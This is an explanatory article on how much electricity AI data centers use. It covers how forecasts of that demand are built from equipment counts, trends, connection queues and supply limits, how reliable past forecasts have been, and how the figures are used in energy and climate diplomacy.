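# AI electricity demand as an argument in energy and climate diplomacy

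## How much electricity does AI use, and why do diplomats argue about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on computers in data centers, and those computers draw electricity day and night. Oil and gas exporters, governments, utilities, technology companies and climate campaigners all cite forecasts of how much more electricity they will need when arguing about energy and climate policy. Some use the forecasts to argue that the world needs more gas, and others to argue for more nuclear reactors, more wind and solar power, faster permits, looser climate goals or fewer data centers.

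Discussions of AI's electricity use usually start with estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. According to its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. Data centers therefore used about 1.7% of the world's electricity and contributed roughly 8% of the year's growth. AI accounts for only part of that use, and analysts have to estimate how much.

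### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with its own cooling and power supply. The servers are kept in racks, each about the size of a large refrigerator. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use on average around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, data storage about 5%, and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling varies most, from about 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at some of the smaller ones that businesses run for themselves. Batteries and backup generators are kept for outages and rarely used.

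The largest operators, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Hyperscale sites used about 200 TWh in 2025. Companies that rent space or computing to others used about 170 TWh, and businesses and institutions with their own facilities used about 115 TWh.

An AI-focused data center contains mainly specialized chips for training and running AI models. These chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), perform many calculations in parallel and use a lot of electricity in a small space. A rack of the AI chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, introduced in 2020 drew around 13 kilowatts, while a rack of its later Blackwell generation draws about 130. Because the chips work in step, their demand rises and falls together. The IEA describes repeated swings of more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, which make the site harder for any power plant to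 supply.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) measures power at one moment, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn all year comes to 8.76 TWh. Grid operators worry mostly about gigawatts, since they must be able to meet the highest demand of the year. Fuel use and emissions depend on terawatt-hours.

The world's data centers had about 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025. At full capacity all year, they would have used about 1,000 TWh, but they used 485 TWh because average demand was a little under half of capacity. Converting a developer's announced gigawatts into terawatt-hours at the full rate will therefore overstate the energy roughly twofold, even if the developer builds everything. At the average rate, a 5 GW campus, the size of the largest ones under way in the United States, would use about 21 TWh a year. That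 is still more than four times what all the data centers in Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America used together in 2025.

### Why AI's share is an estimate

AI-focused data centers used about 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects their use to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh, which implies that they used less than about 155 TWh in 2025. That would be at most a third of the electricity used by all data centers and about half a percent of the world's. AI-focused sites may have accounted for as much as 50 TWh of the roughly 70 TWh increase in data center electricity use that year.

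Even a precise figure for electricity use at AI-focused sites would not measure how much electricity AI uses. It would miss some of the AI used by search engines and recommendation systems, which run partly in ordinary data centers, and it would include some specialized chips doing scientific computing unrelated to AI.

Company disclosures do not establish how much electricity AI uses. The IEA estimates that the four big hyperscalers together used 110 TWh in 2024, but it had to infer the figure for Amazon's cloud business from data on water. Google has reported that the median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the internet searches in the world, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each, which is less than 1% of the electricity data centers use.

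Text chat therefore accounts for very little of the total or of the building boom. The rest must go to other work, such as training models, generating video, or running agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Some of these jobs use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. None of the companies that published per-query figures has said how it will divide its planned capacity among them.

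Because the IEA lacks meter readings, it estimates consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, how much power each draws, how busy it is and how much the building adds for cooling. The IEA warns of "substantial uncertainty" about both present consumption and future demand, so the 485 TWh figure is a careful but approximate estimate.

### Where the electricity goes

Three regions account for about 85% of the total. The regional figures below are the IEA's estimates for 2025, and the shares are calculated from them.

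| Region | Installed capacity (GW) | Electricity used (TWh) | Share of world data center use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 224 | 46% |
| China | 28 | 117 | 24% |
| Europe | 17 | 72 | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 17 | 72 | 15% |

The Middle East used 1.7 TWh, but developers have proposed almost 10 GW of new sites there. The region's oil and gas exporters play a large part in the debate. About 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have 9% of data center capacity.

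Data centers also cluster within countries. Northern Virginia has the most important cluster in the world, and Europe's established hubs are Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Data centers use as much as 20 to 30% of all electricity in the states, cities and regions that host such clusters. The newest AI sites follow the same pattern, and 19 of the 21 very large ones that the IEA tracked in the United States lie within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. According to *The Energy and AI Nexus*, a presentation by an IEA analyst (Singh, 2026), a typical hyperscale site uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, while the largest under construction would use as much as 2 million households and the largest announced as much as 5 million.

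An electricity load that is small globally can overwhelm a county and strongly affect a whole country's plans. The IEA expects data centers to drive around half of the growth in US electricity demand through 2030. Worldwide, industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning contribute more to demand growth. People who call AI's demand enormous and people who call it minor are often both quoting correct figures for different places.

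### The institutions

Four international bodies recur in the dispute.

Oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the first oil crisis. It has 32 member countries and 13 association countries, and it covers every fuel and energy technology. It publishes scenarios, which project what would follow from stated assumptions rather than predict what will happen. Ministries and investors use them to plan, so governments have a reason to argue over what goes into them.

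The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) coordinates its members' oil production policies. It also publishes a long-term outlook for world oil and gas demand that competes with the IEA's.

Countries negotiate on climate change under a 1992 treaty, the United Nations climate convention. Its parties meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP, most recently COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any sentence they agree on about AI's electricity use has to be acceptable to both fuel exporters and their critics.

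The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, coordinates radio frequencies and sets technical standards. It has no authority over what kinds of power plants are built, but it brings governments and companies together on the environmental effects of digital technology. It hosted the symposium in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, where Singh spoke in May 2026.

### An argument in four steps

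Speakers who invoke AI's electricity demand tend to follow the same line of reasoning, often with a step or two left unspoken:

1. AI's demand for electricity will be very large.
2. Firm power, meaning electricity that a supplier can deliver at any hour whatever the weather, must meet it.
3. The power must come soon, because countries are competing for economic or military advantage.
4. A given policy should therefore change.

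Each step can be true while the next is false, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Whether future demand looks very large depends on the comparison. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA projects data centers will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under policies governments have adopted or firmly developed. That would be about twice their 2025 use, but still only around 3% of the world's electricity.

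The need for firm power is partly an engineering matter, since data centers require a supply that almost never fails. But not every new plant built for them must be able to run at any hour, because a grid pools many sources, batteries can cover gaps, and some operators can cut their demand when supply is short. Technology companies already hold contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of the sector's consumption, though a contract can match a company's consumption over a year and still leave other plants to supply the power on windless nights. Even with gas plants at the site, the IEA calculates that a developer must build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data center demands to keep the supply reliable as the load swings.

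Speakers who argue that a country must urgently build power for AI usually make two claims without separating them. The first is that the country would lose something important by delaying. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, has said that "countries that provide secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity" will be a step ahead, and many governments now treat data centers as essential to security and competitiveness. But senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centers, and developers in China have cancelled a large number of projects. The second claim is that the speaker's favored source of power would arrive faster than the alternatives, which can be checked against delivery times. A data center can be running two to three years after work begins, while a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places and a new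 gas turbine around five. The IEA doubts that on-site gas plants are a faster route for data centers at scale, though they may appeal to a developer waiting for a grid connection.

The policy conclusion needs the most support but usually gets the least. Its advocates have to show that the change they want would deliver electricity to data centers in time, and that this justifies the effects on household bills and the climate, which is a value judgment that forecasting can't resolve. The IEA expects data centers to cause about 2% of the world electricity sector's emissions in 2035. Outside the few countries where data centers cluster, it is hard to justify loosening a whole economy's climate goal on the basis of such a small share.

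People who accept the same demand forecast can therefore want opposite things. US developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas plants, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of such capacity, mostly in the United States, may be powering data centers by 2030. Advocates of renewables see large, urgent demand as a reason to build more of the energy sources that are already growing fastest. The IEA forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, with each year's increase about double the electricity all data centers used in 2025.

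Others conclude that the demand should be limited. Companies asked to connect 16 GW of data centers in the Canadian province of Alberta, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped connections at 1.2 GW. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 MW. The United States has no national limit, but 20 projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 because of local concerns about the environment and electricity bills, according to a count cited by the IEA.

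## How are forecasts of AI electricity demand made?

Forecasters estimate AI's future electricity demand in four main ways. They count the computing equipment that data centers are expected to hold, extrapolate from past growth, add up the grid connections that developers have requested, or infer demand from the expected supply of chips, turbines or money. Most published forecasts mix these methods. The results depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Two of the best-known forecasts for the United States are within 5% of each other for 2024 but more than 50% apart for 2030.

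### Counting equipment

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which belongs to the US Department of Energy, developed this method over two decades, and the IEA uses a version of it for the whole world. In its simplest form the calculation is:

*Electricity per year = number of chips × maximum power of each chip × utilization × cooling factor × 8,760 hours*

Utilization here means a chip's average power draw as a share of its maximum. The cooling factor, which engineers call power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the electricity that enters the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that at factors of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and electrical losses take 9 to 17% of a site's electricity.

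Take one million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, with 70% utilization and a cooling factor of 1.2. These inputs are illustrative.

1. At full power the chips would draw 1.4 GW.
2. At 70% utilization they draw 0.98 GW on average.
3. Cooling and losses raise that to about 1.18 GW.
4. Over 8,760 hours, the total is about 10.3 TWh.

The same million chips give very different answers when the other inputs change:

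| Utilization | Cooling factor | Electricity per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 15.5 |

Forecasters have to find a value for each input, and some are much better known than others.

Forecasters get chip numbers from market research firms. Berkeley Lab's latest US forecast, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), relies mainly on shipment figures bought from one such firm, IDC, with estimates from another, Omdia, as a check. Each year's stock of servers equals the previous year's stock plus new shipments minus retirements. Analysts estimate shipments from manufacturers' production plans, memory chip output, and sales revenue divided by an estimated average price. Customers order chips only six months to two years ahead, so the later years of any forecast rest on weaker evidence. Between successive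 editions of its forecast, IDC cut expected AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, larger and more powerful chips. A forecaster who multiplied the old number of chips by the new power rating would have counted much of the growth twice.

Location is another source of error. IDC has no figures for how many of the chips that Google, Amazon and other companies design for themselves go to the United States, so Smith and colleagues assume that all of them do. They know this is an overestimate, because Google rents out some of these chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

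Power per chip is easier to look up, but the equipment around each chip also draws power. The Blackwell racks described earlier each hold 72 AI chips and draw about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per AI chip including the other processors, memory and networking. Mughees and colleagues put Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack at 190 to 230 kilowatts, or around 3 kilowatts per AI chip.

Utilization is the least certain input. A server draws power even when it has no work, so the detailed models split its time in two:

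*Average power = busy power × share of time busy + idle power × share of time idle*

Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time. They assume that servers answering users' requests, a job known as inference, will be busy only 20% of the time by 2030, because operators install enough of them for the busiest hours. They set idle power at 20% of the maximum. If a busy server draws its full rated power, an inference server then averages 36% of its maximum. Raising both the busy share and the idle power to 30% brings that average to 51%. For the mix of training and inference servers expected in 2030, the central assumptions give an average of about 46% of maximum power, well below the 70% in the worked example.

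Almost no measurements exist to settle the matter. Berkeley Lab's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40% for inference, and the team lowered it after talking to industry experts. Some of them thought that idle power might reach half of the maximum in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported the original 20%.

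The cooling factor adds less uncertainty to forecasts for AI than to forecasts for computing in general. The IEA puts the 2025 world average at 1.38, with hyperscale sites averaging 1.13 and facilities that businesses run for themselves averaging 1.89. Smith and colleagues estimate 1.145 for US sites that serve AI. An error of 0.1 in that figure would change the demand estimate by about 9%, much less than uncertainty about utilization could.

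Counting equipment works best for forecasts of the next two or three years, for which manufacturers already have orders and factories. One limitation is that Smith and colleagues do not model changes in the availability of grid power, so they assume servers start work on schedule whether or not a utility can connect them.

### Extending past trends

The quickest method is to project past consumption forward at a constant growth rate. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. If their consumption kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030 and about 2,330 TWh in 2035.

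Forecasts that extend past growth depend on which growth rate they use. If AI-focused data centers kept growing at their 2025 rate of 50%, from at most about 155 TWh, they would use nearly 1,180 TWh in 2030, while the IEA expects 465 TWh. Adding the other data centers, with no growth, would bring the total to about 1,500 TWh. That is more than 40% higher than the total from extending the 2025 growth rate of all data centers combined.

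Extending a past trend also misses changes in the growth rate. US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, 14% more than in 2023, according to Smith and colleagues. Growth at that rate would bring the total to about 420 TWh in 2030. Their forecast for that year, based on a count of equipment, is 649 TWh, because shipment data show far more AI servers arriving than in the past. Extending the trend would equally miss a slowdown if orders collapsed.

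For these reasons the large forecasters seldom rely on a trend alone, though they use trends to fill gaps in more elaborate models. For example, IDC's server forecast stopped at 2029, so Smith and colleagues extended its growth rates to 2030. They also extended some of their older assumptions about storage, networking and cooling, which ran only to 2028.

### Adding up connection requests

A developer planning a large data center must ask a utility or grid operator for a connection. Each request includes a place, a size and a date, so adding up the requests gives a forecast with more local detail than any equipment count can provide. Grid planners need that detail because a national total doesn't show which substation will run short of capacity.

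To estimate electricity use from the queue of connection requests, a forecaster multiplies the gigawatts requested by the share that developers will build, by the average share of the connection that the finished sites will use, and by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours a year. According to the IEA, requests from large users in Texas rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, in a state whose highest demand ever was 85 GW. Data centers made up about three-quarters of the 2024 requests. If that share still held, and developers built everything and used half of each connection, data centers in Texas would consume about 755 TWh a year, far more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. If developers built only a tenth, the total would be about 76 TWh. The lower estimate may be no more accurate than the higher one, because nobody knows what share developers will build.

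Even how much of its grid connection a working site uses is poorly documented. Smith and colleagues put the share at around 50%, since operators ask for spare capacity to cover maintenance and failures. At that rate, their estimate of 649 TWh for 2030 would require 148 GW of connections. Many operators are trying to use their connections more fully, and if they succeed, the same 148 GW would carry much more electricity.

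According to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026), planners cannot know a proposed data center's final size, timing or location, or whether the developer will go through with it. Meta, for example, announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and expanded the plan to 5 GW in 2026. Such errors do not average out across a region when a few very large sites cluster around the same substations. Planners also cannot wait for better information, because new power plants and transmission lines generally take three to seven years, longer than the data centers themselves.

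Requests enter official forecasts through the utilities. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) cites a count in which US utilities' five-year forecasts of added peak demand rose from 38 GW to 128 GW between 2023 and 2024, with data centers responsible for about 90 GW. In Britain, developers of 140 proposed data centers could want 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, a news item from the IET, the British engineering institution. Many projects in a queue are never built, which is one reason to treat such totals as a record of developers' interest.

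### Working back from limits

Forecasters can also estimate how fast data centers could grow if demand for them were unlimited. They identify the scarcest input, estimate its supply, and calculate how much electricity the resulting data centers would use.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is one such ingredient. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If those servers ran at half load and cooling added 20% to their electricity use, both illustrative assumptions, each year's servers would add about 130 TWh to annual demand, before subtracting any retired servers. Demand from all data centers grew by about 70 TWh in 2025. The memory limit rules out the most extreme forecasts for the next few years but allows faster growth than in 2025.

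Estimating from investment gives a tighter result. The most advanced AI data centers cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including the computers, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant. The leading hyperscalers and newer cloud companies planned to invest $715 billion in 2026. If they spent it all on such sites, they could buy 14 to 18 GW of capacity, which would use roughly 60 to 75 TWh a year if it drew power at the average rate for data centers. The IEA's central projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year, so spending would have to stay near the 2026 level for five years.

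Forecasts of AI electricity demand depend partly on investors' confidence in AI companies. The IEA expected these companies' investment in 2026 to use almost all the cash from their operations, so they would need to borrow to invest more. They had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

Power equipment is limited mostly by waiting times. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines and grid connections take even longer. Forecasters can use these delays to judge which sites planned for 2028 could have electricity by then.

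Supply limits tend to change, however, and high prices help to raise them. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers responded by building factories, which take around two years to start production. Limits can also tighten without warning. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, for which makers of advanced chips have no adequate substitute, until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its production. A supply limit also gives only the maximum amount of computing that manufacturers could deliver, and customers may want less.

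### The IEA's projection and its alternative cases

The IEA's April 2026 projection combines a count of equipment with a judgment about limits. In its Base Case, data centers use about 950 TWh in 2030 (945 in the detailed tables), nearly double the 2025 figure. The IEA assumes that yearly shipments of AI chips will be 2.2 times as large in 2030 as in 2025, in line with the computer industry's projections. Manufacturers would then add around 20 GW of AI servers a year.

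The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would use 2.8% of that, which the IEA rounds to 3%, and account for just under a tenth of the growth in demand until then.

Three alternative cases change the assumptions:

| Case | What the IEA assumes | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
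| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and industry and governments clear the bottlenecks in chips, equipment and grid connections | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | Present trends in AI, investment and supply limits continue | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI and digital services matches the Base Case, but operators use smaller models and more efficient methods | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | AI earns less than investors hope, adoption slows, and local opposition and power shortages delay sites | 833 | 942 |

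The cases stay close together until 2030, when the highest is 21% above the lowest. By 2035 the gap is 74%, and the IEA describes its figures for that year as exploratory. Another chapter of the same report gives a wider 2035 range of 700 to 1,700 TWh, so people who quote "the IEA's range" may be quoting different numbers.

Project pipelines and investment boomed in the year before the update, yet the IEA left its central projection almost unchanged. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. The same bottlenecks lowered the highest projection, the Lift-Off Case. Data centers' electricity use tripled by 2030 in the 2025 version of that case, but grows to about 2.4 times the 2024 level in the new one. The IEA thinks growth could exceed expectations after 2030, once factories and grids have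 caught up. This is a reasonable way to reconcile booming plans with slow construction, but it makes the 2030 figure depend heavily on how long the shortages last.

Electricity demand in 2035 is 180 TWh lower in the High Efficiency Case than in the Base Case. In the detailed tables, the whole saving is in facilities that businesses run for themselves, which use 37 TWh instead of 234 TWh. Hyperscale and rented sites use slightly more than in the Base Case. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from moving ordinary computing, rather than AI, out of inefficient server rooms.

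The IEA carries its data center projections into the scenarios of the *World Energy Outlook*, its main yearly report, which is why a slightly different figure also circulates. Euronews reported roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario, a figure between those of the Base and Lift-Off cases. In the edition of November 19, 2026, the IEA warned that the surge in data center investment was pushing grids toward their limits. Fewer than 100 planned projects would together need as much power as Britain does at its peak, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). Britain's peak is about 45 GW, so those projects would average at least 450 MW each. Like the queue figures, this comparison adds up proposals and does not project what companies will build. In all three scenarios of the same outlook, cooling accounts for more than 40% of the growth in world energy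 demand to 2035.

None of these figures covers AI's indirect effects on energy demand. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 6 to 19 exajoules. Wide use of AI to run factories, buildings and transport more efficiently could save around 14 exajoules. Data centers themselves would use about 4 exajoules in the Base Case. The indirect effects could raise or lower demand by more than data centers use, but the IEA considers them too uncertain to include in its scenarios.

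### Forecasts for the United States

The most quoted US figure comes from Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report, which projected that data centers would use 6.7 to 12% of national electricity by 2028, or 325 to 580 terawatt-hours according to Mughees and colleagues. Berkeley Lab described this as a doubling or tripling of data center load, which had already tripled over the previous decade.

The successor, which Smith and colleagues published in June 2026, gives a range of 9.5 to 15.3% by 2030, with a central estimate of 11.8%. Most of the increase over the old range comes from extending the forecast by two years. For 2028, the new central estimate is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the old range. The team also slightly lowered its figures for past years, because fewer AI chips had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than it had thought.

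The 2024 report offered only a range, with every uncertain input set low at one end and high at the other. The new one also changes the inputs separately, which makes it possible to see what drives the result:

| Change from the central estimate | US use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2% |
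| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| Inference servers busier and drawing more when idle | 782 | +21% |
| All inputs low | 521 | −20% |
| All inputs high | 843 | +30% |

Assumptions about how operators run their servers affect the estimate of total electricity demand more than a 15% error in the number of chips would. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have data that would reduce this uncertainty, and they could publish it without revealing how many chips they own.

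Data centers' percentage of total demand also depends on how much electricity everyone else will use. Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the body that oversees grid reliability, in which other US demand grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If other demand stayed flat, the same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total instead of 11.8%. The choice of forecast also affects data centers' apparent share of US demand growth. Smith and colleagues put that share at 33%, while the IEA, with a much lower forecast for data centers, puts it at around half.

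The IEA forecasts that US data centers will use 426 TWh in 2030. Its estimate for 2024 was 183 TWh, close to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, and the two groups use broadly the same method. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between the 2030 forecasts mainly to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips. Replacing the IEA's US forecast with theirs would bring the world total for data centers in 2030 to about 1,170 TWh, above even the IEA's Lift-Off Case.

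Other forecasts do not settle which is right. Smith and colleagues report that the consultancy McKinsey's 2024 forecast for 2030 was close to theirs. In February 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, gave a range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh, which includes both Berkeley Lab's central estimate and the IEA's. Estimates of past use agree much more closely. The institute, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group all estimate that US data centers used 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 150 to 200 TWh in 2023.

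### Falling energy per task and rising use

The IEA estimates that the energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. Some of this comes from hardware, as the best AI chips have delivered 30 to 40% more computation per watt each year. Better software has contributed more. Researchers cited by the IEA found that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. Operators also save energy by handling many requests together and by sending easy questions to smaller models.

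Electricity use has risen anyway. Total use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes, so if energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity, they were doing the equivalent of about fifteen times as much work. The large AI providers reported only about three times as many active users over a year, so each user must have been asking for more, or for much heavier work.

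Agents are the clearest example of heavier work. Each step an agent takes, from planning a job to checking the results, uses the model. Many agents also rely on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The IEA estimates that the AI chips use about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text reply from a medium-sized model and about 50 watt-hours for a moderate task by an agent that reasons. At those rates, if one request in a thousand went to such an agent and the rest were for short text replies, that one request would use about as much electricity as the rest combined. An agent can also keep working while its user sleeps, so people's screen time no longer limits demand.

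Efficiency encourages some of this growth because people find more uses for each task as it becomes cheaper. Total consumption can then rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. How far it will go is uncertain. Kauf points out that today's data centers use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The projected growth therefore makes sense only if agents and other demanding uses spread very widely. Kauf infers from the scale of investment that they will, since that investment is evidence of what technology companies expect their customers to want.

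The equipment count depends on the same expectation. It uses the number of chips and how heavily they are used, with no term for the number of tasks or the energy each task takes. A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore lowers the forecast only if companies buy fewer chips or leave more of them idle. If they have bought too many, electricity use will fall by a smaller percentage than the work does, because Berkeley Lab assumes that an idle AI server still draws 20 to 30% of its maximum power.

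## How reliable have the forecasts been?

Forecasts of computing's electricity demand have more often been too high than too low. The most famous failure, from 1999, overstated even consumption at the time several times over. The IEA's central forecast from 2024 looks moderately too high for the world, although it underestimated how fast US data centers would grow. Totals calculated by adding up grid connection requests are the least reliable.

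### The 1999 coal forecast

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by its columnist Peter Huber and the energy consultant Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They thought half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed between Mills and Lovins, who was at the Rocky Mountain Institute, a research group that promotes energy efficiency.

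Huber and Mills counted equipment, as the large forecasters do today, but they guessed quantities that other people had measured. They assumed about 100 million devices on the internet, so 290 TWh comes to 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year for each device and its share of the network. They put a typical PC with its accessories at 1,000 watts. A US environmental official, an electronics industry representative and scientists at Berkeley Lab wrote to Forbes that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts. Because people switch machines off or let them sleep, an office PC with a monitor and printer averaged 60 watts over the year. Huber and Mills had also counted twice as many business PCs as existed.

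Jonathan Koomey, who studied office equipment at Berkeley Lab, then checked Mills's whole calculation with colleagues. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity use, including the power used to manufacture it. The Berkeley team's estimate for the internet alone was about one-eighth of Mills's. Mills's individual errors ranged from a factor of four to a factor of twenty-five, and all overstated electricity use.

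Mills had some reasonable replies. His model gave 6% of national electricity for all computers in 1995, not far above the 4% that a government survey had found for computers in commercial buildings. He also pointed out that official statistics put servers and routers in an "other" category of more than 300 TWh, where their growth could go unnoticed. Koomey answered that nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction, and that the rest included medical equipment and cash machines. National sales figures also weakened Mills's case, since US electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year after that, when internet use was growing rapidly. Koomey conceded that sales totals alone could not settle the question for several more years.

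The forecast was part of an argument about climate policy from the start. The Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal industry's Western Fuels Association, published Mills's underlying report and employed him as its science adviser. In February 2000 he presented the figures at a congressional hearing on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. He argued that policies to reduce coal use were on a "collision course" with the digital economy's need for power.

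People kept citing the numbers after the rebuttal, which exasperated Koomey. The research organization RAND judged the 50% projection completely implausible in 2002, according to *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, Berkeley Lab's web page on the dispute. A presentation for NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, still uses the episode as a warning about forecasting. By 2010, data centers used about 2% of US electricity. That figure excludes PCs, but including them would not bring the total close to half.

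### Flat use in the 2010s, then rapid growth

Over the next decade, forecasts that assumed electricity use must rise with the amount of computing proved wrong. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that the world's data centers used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown more than sixfold. They criticized several "oft-cited yet simplistic analyses" that showed consumption doubling. Electricity use grew slowly because newer servers did more work per watt, operators ran more jobs on each machine, and companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to hyperscale sites.

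The United States followed the same pattern until 2018, when its data centers used 76 TWh, or 1.9% of the country's electricity, about the same share as in 2010. By 2025 they used more than 200 TWh, or 4.8%, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). That is growth of roughly 15% a year. A forecast that extended the flat trend of the 2010s to 2025 would have predicted well under half of the electricity data centers actually used.

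Efficiency could slow the growth again, but one of the main savings of the 2010s, from better cooling and power supply, is largely used up. Eliminating all remaining cooling and power-supply losses at hyperscale sites would cut their total electricity use by less than 12%, so further large savings have to come from chips and software.

Forecasts are hard to check because researchers disagree about past consumption. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a web article by a co-author of a review of the field, gives estimates for 2020 that range from 196 TWh to 400 TWh. The review covered 258 published estimates and found only two research groups with credible global models, and these two groups produced the conflicting figures. A forecast of 196 TWh for 2020 would therefore match the lowest estimate but be about half the highest.

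### The 1,000 TWh forecast for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA wrote in *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023* that data centers' consumption "could reach more than 1 000 TWh in 2026", and people have quoted the statement ever since. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, so their consumption would have to more than double in one year to reach that level.

The figure also included cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to process transactions and earn new coins. The body of the report, reprinted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), gives a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies together, with a base case of just over 800. It puts cryptocurrencies at about 110 TWh in 2022 and 160 TWh in 2026. The IEA gave the 160 TWh estimate only for its base case, so the table below assumes the same amount in the low and high cases.

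| | 2022 (TWh) | 2026, low (TWh) | 2026, base (TWh) | 2026, high (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 460 | 620 | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 110 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Data centers, including AI | 350 | 460 | 640 | 890 |

If data centers' electricity use grows by 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 570 TWh. The base case would then be about 13% too high and the high case more than 50% too high. A 13% error over four years would be respectable for a young and poorly measured industry. But the IEA's summary gave the public the top of the range, in a sentence that mentioned only data centers. DatacenterDynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* described 1,000 TWh as a worst case, though its headline predicted a doubling.

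In mid-2024 the IEA estimated that data centers alone had used 1 to 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022 and would use 1.5 to 3% by 2026, as reported in Current±'s *Global electricity demand growth in 2024 to be highest in five years*. Their share in 2025 was 1.7%, near the bottom of the range forecast for 2026.

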